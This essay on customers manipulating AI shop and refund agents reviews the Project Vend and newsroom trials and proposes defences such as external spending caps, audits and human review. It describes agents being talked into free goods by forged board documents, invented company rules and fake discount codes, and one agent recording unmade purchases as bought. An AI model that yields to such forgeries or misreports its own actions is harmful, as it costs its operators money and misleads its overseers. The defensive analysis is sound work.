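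Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that employees also invented their own discount codes, and one got 100% off. On one day in April, discounted sales of tungsten cubes reduced the agent's net worth by 17%.

It isn't clear how much of that loss came from manipulation. Anthropic first attributed the loss to the agent quoting prices without looking up what the cubes cost. *Project Vend* (2025), the company's later account of a second phase, describes "mischievous" employees goading the agent into selling at a loss. The difference matters for a threat model, because an agent that sets prices without checking its costs will lose money to honest customers too.

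In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed how the shop worked. The agent could always see what it had paid for an item and could take payment before placing an order. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, managed the first.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so these may have replaced some of the discounts and free items. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The shop did begin to make money, though the manager may have hindered this.

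Anthropic notes that the employees had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new design. Some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price, and one episode ended with the agent announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive of the business.

### The newsroom trial

As its own staff lost interest, Anthropic offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal in November 2025. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the next three weeks in an article republished by To Vima.

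The agent kept to its rules while only a handful of people could message it, but began to break them after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it declared that everything would be free for a day. Another journalist cited a company rule that didn't exist, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. The PlayStation cost several times the agent's spending limit, so a person presumably approved it. By then the agent was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

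Anthropic then installed a newer version with Seymour Cash in charge. It refused to lower prices until the first reporter produced forged board documents. Both agents eventually accepted them and made everything free again.

The trial is more worrying than the sum lost suggests. One person's success lowered the price for everybody, so the agent also lost money on customers who weren't willing to lie. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent might have lost track of its instructions as conversations piled up. If they are right, many casual users can together manipulate a system that would have resisted each of them alone, and the formula would underestimate the loss because it treats attempts as independent.

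None of the participants quoted in these accounts mentions guilt. To Vima reports Stern's summary, "Profits collapsed. Newsroom morale soared", and her description of colleagues teasing the agent and working together to outsmart it. Anthropic wrote that its employees "were having fun" while helping to find flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team of testers, praised the journalists as eloquent red teamers.

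The people in the newsroom had good reason to think they were doing nothing wrong, since Anthropic had set up the experiment to find out how the agent would fail. The trial therefore can't show how customers would treat a shop that hadn't invited them to attack it. But people still spent hours arguing over free snacks, far more effort than the snacks were worth, and a company that expected only profitable attacks would not have anticipated this.

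A later agent did better. Lichtenberg (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs had asked about 25 Fortune journalists to try Vendo, an agent that was buying supplies for a conference. They too tried to break it. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter that claimed official approval. It had more trouble with the volume of requests, and recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them. The group was smaller and the task narrower than in the newsroom, so the two cases aren't directly comparable.

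### A refund agent with four kinds of user

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that can refund up to £60 without asking for the goods back. The asset is the refund budget, and the attackers are people who ask for money they know the shop doesn't owe them. The shop could sort them by motive:

| User | Motive | Excuse, if any | Likely response to deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Easy money | "The shop can afford it", or none because it's only a bot | Many stop if they expect a person to read the claim or an audit to catch it |
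| Curious tester | Seeing what the agent will agree to | None needed if they give the money back | Warnings may make it a better challenge |
| Aggrieved customer | Getting even for bad service | "They owe me" | Warnings may add to the grievance, while a fair settlement may remove it |
| Professional fraudster | Income | None needed | Ignores appeals to conscience, and leaves when the fraud stops paying or arrest looks likely |

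Of the predicted responses, the one for opportunists has the most support from experiments, while the one for curious testers is largely a guess. The categories also overlap, since a tester who finds that a false claim works may decide to keep the money.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how to estimate what each group would cost in a year. Aggrieved customers may be owed some of what they obtain, so only the rest counts as a loss.

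| User | People who try | False claims each | Share paid | Loss per paid claim | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 4,000 | 1 | 60% | £25 | £60,000 |
| Curious tester | 1,000 | 3 | 10% | £10 | £3,000 |
| Aggrieved customer | 1,500 | 1 | 60% | £40 | £36,000 |
| Professional fraudster | 5 | 200 | 50% | £60 | £30,000 |
| Total | 6,505 | | | | £129,000 |

The opportunists cost the shop 4,000 × 1 × 0.6 × £25 = £60,000. Each fraudster costs it £6,000, 400 times as much as the average opportunist, but the five fraudsters together account for less than a quarter of the total.

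Now suppose that only 2,500 opportunists would have tried the same thing with a human clerk, who would also have paid 60% of their claims. They would have cost £37,500 (2,500 × 0.6 × £25). Introducing the agent therefore adds £22,500 a year in losses, three quarters of what the fraudsters take. An engineer who tested only how often each accepts a false claim would miss this increase, because the agent is no easier to fool than the clerk.

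Motives also help the shop predict what a countermeasure would do. A notice saying that employees read the claims would save £18,000 if it deterred 30% of opportunists and nobody else. A check that blocked half of the fraudsters' successful claims would save £15,000. Neither would do much about the losses from aggrieved customers, which the shop might reduce by delivering its parcels on time.

The engineer who wanted to ignore motives still has a strong point. Suppose the fraudsters automate and submit 4,000 claims each instead of 200. They would then take 5 × 4,000 × 0.5 × £60, or £600,000, about six times as much as everyone else combined. The shop should therefore first limit what any one attacker can take, whatever the motive. After that, most of the remaining loss may come from ordinary customers, and their motives become worth studying.

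### What the public records show

A real company would need evidence to replace the invented numbers, and public records provide little of it. Of the first 37 case studies in the ATLAS catalogue, 26 are exercises, mostly by security researchers, and 11 are incidents. MITRE lists those responsible for the incidents as follows:

| Who was responsible | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 6 |
| Fraudsters or cybercriminals | 3 |
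| Security researchers | 1 |
| Users of the message board 4chan | 1 |

The 4chan case is the only one that clearly involves ordinary internet users. In 2016 they got Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, to produce abusive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Even they were taking part in a coordinated attack, which is quite different from idle curiosity. MITRE gives a sum actually taken for only two of these incidents, the tax fraud ($77 million) and the unemployment fraud ($3.4 million).

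Determined attackers account for nearly all the financial damage in these records, but a catalogue of notable attacks is likely to miss small ones. It would take 136,000 undeserved refunds of $25 to match the unemployment fraud, and probably none of them would become a case study. Misuse reports from AI companies and security agencies can't show what share of the total harm casual users cause, because they tend to describe selected campaigns by scammers, hackers and state-backed groups, many of whom use AI against other people instead of cheating an AI agent.

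Evidence about casual users has the opposite gap. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about a quarter of regular chatbot users had tried to get round a refusal, but the survey didn't measure whether this harmed anyone. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much money AI agents pay out on false claims, who makes those claims, or whether human clerks paid out less. Companies may not know either, because a false claim that succeeds looks the same as a true one in their accounts.

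An airline could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning lost-luggage claims to a clerk or a bot, with the same rules for both, so that dishonest passengers couldn't choose the bot. If claims averaged £520 with the clerk and £540 with the bot, the difference would come to £1 million over 50,000 claims. The airline could measure this difference without knowing which passengers had lied. Some of it might come from honest passengers who are too embarrassed to tell a clerk everything they lost. To check, the airline could ask a random sample from each group for receipts after they had submitted their claims.

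## Designing systems that users are less inclined, and less able, to manipulate

A shop that loses money on false refund claims can try to get fewer customers to lie, or it can make their lies more likely to fail or limit how much it loses when they succeed. In the formula for expected loss, the first approach reduces the number of people who try and how often they try, while the second reduces the share of attempts that succeed and the cost of each success.

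### Measures that follow from the explanations

If customers see no victim, the shop can name one, as long as the victim is real. For example, an online marketplace might tell customers that refunds come out of the seller's account. There is little evidence that this works. Americans in the Trust game still exploited an AI agent that earned money for an institution, so naming a particular person seems more promising than naming a company.

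If customers don't feel judged by an AI agent, the shop can try to make them feel judged. An avatar that makes eye contact might help a little, but a real employee is a safer choice. The employee may have to take part in the conversation, because the Zurich students lied freely on a form even though they knew that researchers would receive it. That would use up much of the money the shop saved by introducing the agent. If the agent is built on one of Anthropic's models, the shop can't pass it off as a person instead, because Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires companies to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI.

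Audits make lies easier to detect, so they should deter people under all four explanations. However, the one experiment that varied an audit notice gave only borderline support for this.

A shop can start removing customers' excuses for cheating by removing their grievances, for instance by compensating them quickly for late deliveries. Presenting the agent as a partner instead of a servant may help too. The shop can also make it harder to cheat without telling an explicit lie, since people in the die-roll experiments cheated far less when they couldn't be vague. A refund agent that asks "Did the parcel arrive?" therefore seems better than one that lets a customer complain about "delivery problems" and infers that the parcel is missing.

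Curious users need a permitted way to test the system. Anthropic bans jailbreaking only "without prior authorization" and lets some security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted safeguards. A shop could offer a copy of its agent that handles no real money and pay people who report weaknesses. Some testers would still prefer the real agent, but they would find it harder to claim they had no other way to satisfy their curiosity.

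### Warnings on websites and hacked computers

The largest trial of warnings took place on Pornhub's UK site and was aimed at people searching for sexual images of children. Anyone who used a banned search term saw a warning that their behaviour was illegal, along with a chatbot called reThink, which directed them to a service that helps people stop. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet, developed reThink with another charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. According to IWF, the site's owner, Aylo, bans more than 28,000 search terms.

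IWF's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* reports that the site displayed the chatbot 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023, and that searches for the material fell over that period. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot* page, a single warning was enough in 82% of sessions. Far fewer people sought help, with 1,656 requests for more information, or about one for every 1,700 times the chatbot appeared.

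These figures probably overstate what the warnings achieved. Everyone who used a banned term saw a warning, so the site had no comparison group. Some people would have stopped after one search anyway or moved to another site. The evaluators' slides, *reThink Chatbot*, note that the effect weakened over time and recommend changing the warning page to keep people's attention.

The criminologist David Maimon and colleagues did have a comparison group in two experiments they published in 2014. They set up computers for intruders to break into, only some of which displayed a banner warning against unauthorised access. In the experiments, which recorded 1,058 and 3,768 break-ins, the banner shortened intruders' stays but did not make them leave immediately or reduce the number of break-ins. Customers tempted to pad a claim are presumably less committed than people who have just broken into a computer,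 so a warning might affect them more, but they may also take it as an accusation.

### Honesty prompts

Reminding people to be honest is cheaper than auditing them, and research once suggested that it could work almost as well. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more truthful when they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Their most striking evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers reported driving about 10% more miles when they signed first, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

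The same five researchers and two others tried to repeat the finding. In 2020 they reported no effect in five new experiments with 4,559 people, or when they closely repeated one of the original laboratory studies with 1,235 people. The following year, the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence of fabrication in the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

Another well-known result failed to replicate. In a 2008 paper, students who had recalled ten books exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, but students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication whose main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. When participants could cheat, those who had tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books.

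Explicit promises have done better. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and US, who played a tax game for real money. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, but neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best. A shop therefore has some reason to try a declaration, but it would have to test the wording, and people may feel less bound by a promise to a chatbot.

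### How to answer an abusive user

Studies of insults show whether a system's replies can change how people behave. Verbal abuse makes up from about 10% to more than 40% of what people say to artificial agents, according to research cited in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018).

In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) tested a chatbot's replies to offensive remarks from real users of Amazon's Alexa. Over three months in 2020, they collected 13,276 conversations in which users said something offensive. The chatbot used one type of reply throughout each conversation, and they counted how often users were offensive again.

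| Reply to an offensive remark | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 95.2% |
| Politely declines to discuss it | 91.8% |
| Says the remark is inappropriate, then changes the subject | 47.1% |
| Politely declines, then changes the subject | 46.6% |
| Sympathises with the user's wish to discuss it, then changes the subject | 43.2% |
| Politely declines, uses the user's name, then changes the subject | 40.6% |

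Changing the subject halved repeat offences, while telling users off added nothing. The second result is weak evidence against the idea that users only need to feel judged, because a scripted rebuke may feel no more like real judgment than the recorded voice in the Zurich experiment. The figure for asking users why may be partly artificial, since people who answer truthfully may repeat the offensive words.

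These results don't transfer easily to manipulation. A customer who wants an undeserved refund will still want it after the agent asks about their favourite musician. Li and colleagues also worry that smoothly changing the subject teaches people that abuse has no consequences, especially as more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual and Alexa has a female voice by default. Competition rules prevented them from testing a reply that tells users their conversations are not private, which is the reply most relevant to the judgment view.

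Replies that people consider appropriate may not stop abuse. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked people to rate how appropriate replies were, and polite refusal scored highly. But on Alexa, users offended again nine times out of ten after a polite refusal that didn't change the subject.

Other researchers have tried to make people feel remorse. In *Please Be Nice*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated encounters in which people bullied a robot with increasing severity. Empathetic spoken replies quickly made participants less inclined to bully by making them feel remorse, although some people's dispositions could override this effect. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments by Marieke Wieringa at Radboud University in which people were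 more likely to feel guilty about shaking a robot if it cried or its eyes grew larger. But earlier studies reviewed in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* found that people were generally unmoved by robots' pleas for sympathy.

A refund agent that acts hurt might make a rude customer feel bad, but the customer could apologise and still lie about the parcel. A shop that has its software act this way to limit refunds would also be manipulating its customers.

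### Letting Claude end conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a conversation in its consumer chat apps. Claude may do so when a user asks it to, or as a last resort when a user remains abusive or keeps making harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect them (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). Anthropic instructs it not to end the conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

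The company's main reason was that AI models might have interests that matter morally, a concern known as model welfare. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether they do, but thinks precautions that take little effort are worthwhile. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and in simulations it tended to end such conversations when it could.

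Claude's ability to end "distressing" conversations seems unlikely to stop jailbreakers, although Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* suggested that it might be the beginning of the end for them. A user can start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The feature makes persisting slightly less convenient, and some jailbreakers may enjoy the extra challenge.

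In *Claude's Right to Die?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman (2025) criticise the policy on its own terms. They argue that if anything has welfare, it is each separate running copy, or instance, of Claude, because instances don't share information and can behave quite differently. On their view, an instance survives only as long as its beliefs and desires continue, usually for one conversation. An instance that ends its conversation may therefore be ending its own existence without having understood the choice.

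The argument depends on treating the instance, not the underlying model, as the one with interests. It would also apply to any user who permanently abandons a chat, since that ends an instance too, and most people would not accept that conclusion. Goldstein and Lederman acknowledge this, and reply that users need not always do what is best for an instance, and that the pause before a saved chat resumes is more like dreamless sleep.

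Anthropic extended the policy in October 2026 with a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases with "no discernible purpose" and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that ending the chat remains the main response on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the new rule doesn't explicitly mention banning users, although the company can suspend accounts for any breach of its usage policy.

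IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a backlash and a debate about whether to treat software like a person. The mockery in The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* suggests that a company's concern for its model won't persuade everyone that abusing it harms anyone.

The cruelty rule also seems to miss most manipulation. Someone who threatens Claude to get a forbidden answer has an obvious purpose, so the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking fits better. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic, 2026). That total includes people who broke other rules, such as those on which countries may use Claude, so it doesn't show how likely a jailbreaker is to lose an account.

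### What a more human-like system costs

Human-like features reduced misconduct in some of the shop experiments, but giving an agent a face, a voice and a life story can also lead users to become attached to it. When the maker of Replika restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, some users described grief at the change in a companion they had come to love. Few people will become this attached to a refund agent, but a company that uses one character for all its services may also be designing for lonely customers.

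Making a system seem human can also lead people to trust it more than they should. Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated language model. Participants saw the system as more human, and rated its information as more accurate, when they heard the answers as well as read them.

People may also tell such a system too much. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, a simple chatbot she had watched him build. If a customer tells a friendly refund agent that they missed a delivery because of chemotherapy, the shop has medical information it didn't need. It then has to protect that information from anyone who later manipulates the agent.

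The harm may extend to people who never use the system. In experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill, people who saw machines as having social and emotional abilities came to see other humans as less human and became more willing to accept poor treatment of employees. If that happened in a shop, software meant to protect the refund budget could make customers less considerate towards the staff.

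For a refund agent, these costs seem hard to justify, because a real employee can make customers feel judged without any pretence.

### Making manipulation fail or cost little

For the second aim, engineers assume that someone will eventually talk the agent into something, so they limit what it can do. An agent without access to other customers' addresses can't reveal them, and one that can refund £60 at most can't refund the full price of a laptop. A fraudster can still ask for many small refunds, so the shop also needs limits per customer and per day.

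These limits should be outside the model. Anthropic's usage policy applies this principle to dangerous machinery. When its models control equipment without human approval, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed or force. Likewise, a shop should have its payment system enforce the refund cap rather than rely on the agent's instructions. The payment system should take the price from the order record and the delivery status from the courier, since the customer can't change either by arguing. A second AI agent is a weaker check if it reads the same conversation. In the newsroom trial, forged board documents fooled both the shop agent and its manager.

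Costly or irreversible actions need human approval, but rules written for other purposes may not require it. Anthropic says a qualified person must review an AI recommendation on the outcome of an insurance claim. Where the law allows, it exempts decisions wholly in the claimant's favour, such as paying the claim. This makes sense for a rule meant to protect claimants, but a dishonest claimant wants exactly that decision. An insurer that wants protection from fraud has to add its own approval step for these decisions.

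The reviewer should see the original evidence as well as the agent's summary, because an agent that has accepted a lie will probably repeat it. Reviewers also need enough time to disagree, since someone who has to judge a claim every ten seconds will approve nearly all of them.

Audits can find fraud that the other checks miss. The shop can investigate a random sample of paid claims, recover money where it finds fraud, and fix weaknesses that several people have exploited. A random sample also lets the shop estimate its total losses to fraud, which it couldn't do by investigating only the claims that look suspicious.

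### Both aims in one refund agent

The online shop whose agent can refund up to £60 without a return could combine these measures as follows.

| Measure | What it does | Explanation it addresses | Evidence that it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers that a refund comes out of a named seller's account, if true | Discourages lying | Users see no victim | Weak |
| Have an employee join the chat for larger claims | Discourages lying and may catch it | Users feel that no one is judging them | Good for simple reports, untested for refund chats |
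| Ask exactly what happened, and settle real complaints quickly | Discourages lying | Users excuse a wrong | Indirect |
| Offer a test version that pays out no real money | Diverts curious users | Users see nothing wrong | None yet |
| Announce and carry out random audits | Discourages lying and recovers money | All four | Mixed |
| Limit each account to two refunds a year without proof | Reduces losses | None, it works whatever the motive | Not needed |
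| Check claims against order and courier records | Makes lies fail | None, it works whatever the motive | Not needed |

The obvious first step is to limit each account to two refunds a year without proof. In the invented figures for this shop, five professional fraudsters take £30,000 a year. Under this limit, a fraudster with ten accounts could take £1,200 at £60 a refund, so the five could take £6,000 between them. An honest customer who lost three parcels in a year would have to send proof for the third.

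The limit does nothing about the 4,000 opportunists, who make one false claim each and together cost the shop £60,000. Having employees review every request would probably be too expensive. If the shop receives 100,000 requests a year and each takes three minutes to review, the work would cost £80,000 at £16 an hour. Reviewers would have to prevent 62% of the original £129,000 loss to cover that cost. If a tenth of requests exceed £40, reviewing only those would cost £8,000.

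Audits are cheaper, but they shouldn't deter a customer who only compares gains and losses. If the shop audits 10% of paid claims, catches every lie among them and takes back the money, the average gain from a lie that wins £25 falls only to £22.50. To cancel that gain, anyone caught would have to lose another £225, perhaps by having a valuable account closed. If an audit notice works without such a penalty, it is probably because customers hate being found out or overestimate the risk.

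The shop can find out by showing the notice to a random half of its customers. It should count abandoned requests and lost repeat business as well as refunds. It should also check courier records for a sample of customers who abandoned a request. If many of them really had lost a parcel, the notice is saving money by frightening honest customers, and the shop should reword it or take it down.
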